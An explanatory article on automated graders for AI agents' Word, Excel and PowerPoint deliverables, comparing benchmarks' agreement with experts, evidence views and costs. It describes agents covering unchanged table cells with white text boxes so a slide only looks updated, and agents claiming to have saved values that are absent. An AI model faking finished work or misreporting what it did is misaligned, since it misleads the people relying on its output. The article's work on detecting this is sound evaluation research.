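For workbooks, the grader also has to export the sheets as CSV, because a wide table can run off the rendered page. According to the prompt, this gives exact, unrounded values. But by default, LibreOffice exports only the first sheet and writes numbers as displayed, so the total in budget.xlsx would come out as 1,000. A longer command exports every sheet with unformatted values:

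```
soffice --headless --convert-to \
  'csv:Text - txt - csv (StarCalc):44,34,UTF8,1,,0,false,false,false,false,false,-1' \
  budget.xlsx
```

The grader has to inspect the whole file and rule out faults in its tools before it marks something as missing. For example, if a total is blank on the rendered page, the grader must read the formula or calculate the result before failing the workbook.

The prompt has a similar safeguard for page limits. The grader counts a Word file's pages in LibreOffice and passes a file that is exactly one page over the limit, since Word might fit the same text on fewer pages. This keeps a good one-page memo from being failed wrongly, but it also passes a memo that runs to two pages in Word. For an eighty-page report, one page of tolerance may be too little.

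For decks, the grader counts the slide files in the package. That count includes hidden slides and can include slides that the agent removed from the running order without deleting their files.

Most of this advice is meant to prevent false fails. The prompt has no similar rule to prevent false passes, such as checking that required text is somewhere the reader will see it.

### How often the MKA grader agreed with experts

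Singh and colleagues tested the grader on one submission from each of 50 tasks. Three experts graded each submission without knowing which model had produced it, and the grader ran three times on the same files. Agreement is the share of expert–grader pairs that gave the same verdict on a criterion, with more weight for important criteria.

The grader agreed with the experts 96.2 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8 per cent of the time. Since most criteria passed, two graders would often agree by chance. The researchers put chance agreement at 57.6 per cent, which gives a Cohen's kappa of

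*κ* = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.91.

False passes made up 2.4 per cent of all verdicts and false fails 1.4 per cent. The experts had failed only about a third of the criteria, so the false-pass rate was 7.1 per cent of the criteria they failed, while the false-fail rate was 2.1 per cent of those they passed.

Singh and colleagues attribute the false passes mainly to leniency. The grader sometimes credited a correct value that the agent had mentioned only as an alternative to its final answer, or correct content that lacked a required label. The false fails occurred when the grader matched text or structure too strictly, or read the code of an interactive file without running it. In most of these cases, the grader had the evidence but misjudged it, so another view would not have helped.

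That may not be true of the criteria that the study left out. The experts judged only those weighted 3 to 5 on a five-point scale. Criteria weighted 1 or 2 make up 48 per cent of the benchmark and include formatting checks, for which the choice of view matters a great deal. Word, PowerPoint and Excel files are also the main deliverable in only 54 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers don't give separate error rates for them.

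They also didn't test the grader with a view removed. Their experiment without image viewing changed the tools of the agent doing the work, not the grader's. The 96.2 per cent therefore shows that a grader with several views can be accurate, but not how much each view contributed.

Comparing this figure with other graders' results doesn't settle the question either. The APEX-Agents judge, which works from extracted text, matched experts on 98.5 per cent of verdicts, but most of the tasks asked for a message instead of a file. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, uses an agent called Gandalf to grade Excel and PowerPoint files, and Gandalf's verdicts matched bankers' 88.2 per cent of the time.

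| Grader | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| MKA's grader | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Gandalf on BankerToolBench | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| GDPval's automated grader | 65.7% | 70.8% |

All three graders can inspect files with tools. Their agreement with people seems to depend largely on how clear the question is. Experts rarely disagree about whether the value stated in an MKA criterion is present, but they often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, which is what graders judge in GDPval.

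### Separate judges in PPTArena

MKA's grader chooses which view to use, whereas *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) gives each view to a separate judge. The PPTArena benchmark has 100 decks with 2,125 slides and 1,340 edits. Each task includes the original deck, a correct version and a detailed list of requirements that the agent doesn't see.

One judge scores instruction following from 0 to 5 using structural diffs, which list differences in the contents and markup of the original, submitted and correct decks. The other scores visual quality on the same scale from images of the submitted and correct slides. If the task is to change the heading colour throughout the deck, the first judge can tell from the diffs whether the agent changed the theme or coloured each heading separately, and the second can tell from the images whether the headings are still readable against the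 background.

The visual judge receives only slides that a similarity measure marks as noticeably changed. This keeps prompts short but can hide a small fault, as image similarity did when Park and colleagues used it to grade Word edits.

The researchers compared the judges' scores with those of 25 experts on a tenth of the benchmark. The correlation was 0.72 for instruction following and 0.81 for visual quality. *ACE* (2026), which describes a slide-editing agent, uses GPT-5.5 to judge the same two qualities. With ties excluded, the model chose the same deck as most human raters in 80 per cent of 41 comparisons for instruction following and 76 per cent of 37 for visual quality.

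A high correlation means that the judge and the experts tend to rank work similarly, but their scores can still differ. In PPTArena, experts gave the researchers' own agent, PPTPilot, 3.86 for instruction following and 3.81 for visual quality. The judges gave it 2.57 and 2.69 on the full benchmark. The samples differ, but gaps of more than a point suggest that the judges were harsher. Harsher scoring does little harm when the scores are used only to rank agents, but it would matter if a file needed at least 3 to pass.

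Ofengenden and colleagues did remove a view from the grader. They scored PPTPilot's work with three set-ups:

| Set-up | Instruction following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with all the evidence | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Two judges, without structural diffs | 3.76 | 4.54 |
| Two judges, with structural diffs | 2.36 | 2.40 |

Without the diffs, the score for instruction following rose by 1.4 points, as one would expect if some failed edits look fine in a picture. The researchers conclude that the first two set-ups were too lenient and the third was well calibrated.

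The table doesn't establish this, because a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. The human study tested only the third set-up, so there is no equivalent check on the other two. The experts' average scores for PPTPilot are closer to those from the set-up without diffs, though they come from a smaller sample.

The visual judge is supposed to receive images and no diffs, so removing the diffs shouldn't affect its score. Yet the score rose from 2.40 to 4.54 when they were removed, which suggests that something else differed between the set-ups.

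### Tests that remove evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on a different kind of work. It studied graders of personal-assistant tasks, such as tracking a month's spending and updating a savings report. The evidence for grading these tasks is in the final state of the user's data and in the trace, a log of the agent's actions and what its tools returned.

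Their grader, Sauron, searches both. It identified unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96 on a set of 860 criteria. F1 here combines the share of unmet criteria Sauron found with the share of its fail verdicts that were correct. Without the trace, F1 fell by 0.15. Putting the full trace in the prompt instead of letting Sauron search it raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

In a second test, the researchers planted faults in the agent's work and compared each faulty version with a clean one. A grader's score was its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean versions, for a score of 0.95. Gandalf, the grader from *BankerToolBench*, scored 0.67 when given the full trace.

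The difference was largest when the agent's claims didn't match the final state, such as when an agent says it saved a value that isn't there. Sauron scored 0.90 on these faults. Gandalf scored −0.27, meaning it flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, even though it had access to both the trace and the state.

Graders of Office files could have the same problem. A grader given both a workbook's formulas and its page image might still miss a disagreement between them unless something makes it compare the two. The effect may be larger or smaller for Office files, though. Sanayei and colleagues also planted the faults themselves, so their grader may have had an advantage.

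Studies of question answering have removed text or images from documents more directly. In *MoDora* (2026), accuracy on two test sets fell by about 13 per cent without the text, and by 12 and 5 per cent without the page regions.

*Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) compares answers from text alone with answers from text and a page image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 3 to 48 points across eight comparisons. The largest gain came where only 3.1 per cent of the answers from text alone were correct, probably because the converter had recovered almost no text. Office files store their text directly, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide for them.

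An average can hide the effect of changing views. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), replacing images with extracted text raised scores by 8.5 points on 129 questions about text and lowered them by 4.6 points on 285 questions about charts and figures. Over all 414 questions, the average change was only

(129 × 8.5 − 285 × 4.6) / 414 ≈ −0.5 points.

Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the choice of view hardly mattered.

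### Three ways to combine the views

The simplest method is to give one judge every view, so the developer doesn't have to predict which one each criterion needs. But this makes the prompt longer, and more evidence doesn't always help, as Wu and colleagues found when they added images to the text of complex tables.

The second method assigns each criterion to a view in advance. To choose one, the developer can imagine the smallest change that would make a good file fail the criterion, then look for the view where that change appears. For recalculation, that change is replacing the formula with its current result, which shows only in the object model. For the budget submission, the assignments could be:

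| Criterion | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|
| The total equals the sum of the lines | Recalculated result |
| The total recalculates when a line changes | Formula, and a test with changed inputs |
| The memo quotes the workbook's total | Extracted text |
| The memo states that the figure excludes tax | Extracted text to find the words, page image to confirm that they print |
| The options are side by side | Page image |
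| All text on the slide is legible | Page image |

This keeps the evidence short and makes grading more consistent, but it can fail when an agent builds a file in an unexpected way. If the agent pastes the memo's opening paragraph into the document as a picture, the recipient can read the total, but a grader with only extracted text may report that it's missing. The manager may well object to the picture because she can't edit it, but that belongs under a separate criterion.

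The third method lets an agent choose which views to use. A grader that finds no total in the text can render the page and find the total in a picture. But it may never render the page, just as GPT-5 rarely looked at its own GDPval files until the researchers told it to.

Developers also disagree about where an agent should start. MKA's grader usually starts from rendered pages. The Excel grader in *DUET* has to confirm important claims from the workbook's cells, formulas and formatting rules, and open a screenshot for anything visual, such as charts or highlighting. It also has to treat the agent's own summary as a claim to check, however confident it sounds. The two approaches may suit different files, because most errors in a financial model are in its cells, while many faults in a deck appear only on the rendered slide.

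A developer can combine the second and third methods by requiring certain evidence for each criterion and letting the agent look further if it needs to. The grader could then return its verdict in this form:

```json
{
  "criterion": "The memo states that the figure excludes tax",
  "text_evidence": "Footnote 1: Excludes tax.",
  "page_evidence": "memo-1.png, bottom of the page",
  "satisfied": true
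}
```

A program can reject any verdict with an empty evidence field but can't tell whether the grader described the evidence correctly. A second model can check that. Sauron, for example, compares simple values by program and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. When Sanayei and colleagues turned off both checks, F1 fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40 per cent.

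Agents that produce Office files already combine the views. In late 2025, Anthropic published skills, which are instructions that its Claude models can load for document work. The Word skill uses Pandoc to read text, the unpacked XML for comments and complex formatting, and LibreOffice with pdftoppm to make page images. The PowerPoint skill reads text with MarkItDown and makes thumbnails of the slides. The Excel skill uses openpyxl for formulas and LibreOffice to recalculate them. These skills help an agent create and check its own files. A grader could use the same tools, but the skills are not evidence of how accurate its verdicts would be.

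### When two views disagree

Suppose the manager's deck shows the budget in a native PowerPoint table. She asks the agent to raise travel from 270,000 to 290,000 in the table and correct the total. The agent covers the two old numbers with white text boxes that contain the new ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that PowerPoint is especially prone to such edits, which look right but leave the table unchanged.

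On the page image, travel is 290,000 and the total is 1,020,000. The object model gives different numbers for the same cells:

```python
frame = next(s for s in slide.shapes if s.has_table)
print(frame.table.cell(3, 1).text)   # 270,000
print(frame.table.cell(4, 1).text)   # 1,000,000
```

Extracted text contains all four numbers but doesn't show that the boxes cover two of them.

The grader should first rule out a tool fault. It can read the table again from the slide's XML, which confirms the old numbers, and then list the other shapes on the slide. Two of them are white-filled text boxes in the same positions as the cells. These boxes cover the cells in the rendered slide, so the two views differ even though both are accurate.

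The verdict then depends on the criterion. The file fails a criterion that requires the agent to update the table. When the manager copies the table into a report, the old figures will come with it, and a screen reader will read them aloud. The same file passes a separate criterion that requires only that the slide display the new total.

A majority vote would have graded the table incorrectly, because the new numbers appear in both the page image and the extracted text. A grader that starts from rendered pages could make the same mistake, since it would see no reason in the image to look further.

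Giving one view priority for every criterion would not work. When an agent writes a workbook with openpyxl, the rendered total may be blank even though the formula is correct. A grader checking the formula should rely on the object model, but one checking what a user sees in Excel has to recalculate the workbook first.

Another possible rule is to run two graders with different views and pass a criterion only if both pass it. Let their false-pass rates be *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their false-fail rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. If their errors are independent, then

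combined false-pass rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>

combined false-fail rate = 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>).

Here is what this would do with the error rates of the property check and the agent judge that Park and colleagues tested on Word edits:

| Rule | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Property check alone | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| Agent judge alone | 12.1% | 12.0% |
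| Pass only if both pass | 0.7% | 26.8% |
| Pass if either passes | 16.9% | 2.0% |

Requiring both graders to pass a file nearly eliminates false passes but fails more than a quarter of the good files. Accepting a pass from either grader reduces false fails but increases false passes. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because two graders may miss the same defect or misread the same ambiguous instruction. Both rules would then help less than the table suggests. Assigning each criterion to the view that contains the relevant evidence can reduce both kinds of error, because graders without that evidence don't affect the verdict.

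### Cost

When a grader combines views, the number of tokens it uses depends more on how often it rereads the file than on how many views it includes. The eighty-page report in the earlier example has 53,000 tokens of text, and its page images add 120,000 at an assumed 1,500 tokens each. The rubric has 40 criteria about content and 10 about appearance.

| Method | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| Text and images together, one call per criterion | 8,650,000 |
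| Only the assigned view, one call per criterion | 3,320,000 |
| Text and images together, one call for all 50 criteria | 173,000 |

Assigning views cuts the input by 62 per cent, while judging everything in one call cuts it by 98 per cent. However, in a single call the judge may lose track of some of the 50 criteria in a long prompt. An agent that opens only the pages it needs can use a shorter prompt, but it normally has to reprocess the conversation so far at every step.

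One compromise is to group criteria that need the same evidence. Sauron does this, so it can use one reading of an account for several verdicts. When Sanayei and colleagues made it investigate each criterion separately, the cost rose by 63 per cent and F1 fell slightly.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron cost about $298 to grade 100 personal-assistant tasks, or roughly $3 per task. A judge that read only the agent's final response cost about 76 cents per task, but its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.96 for Sauron. At those prices, grading 100,000 attempts in reinforcement learning would cost about $298,000 with Sauron and $76,000 with the cheaper judge.
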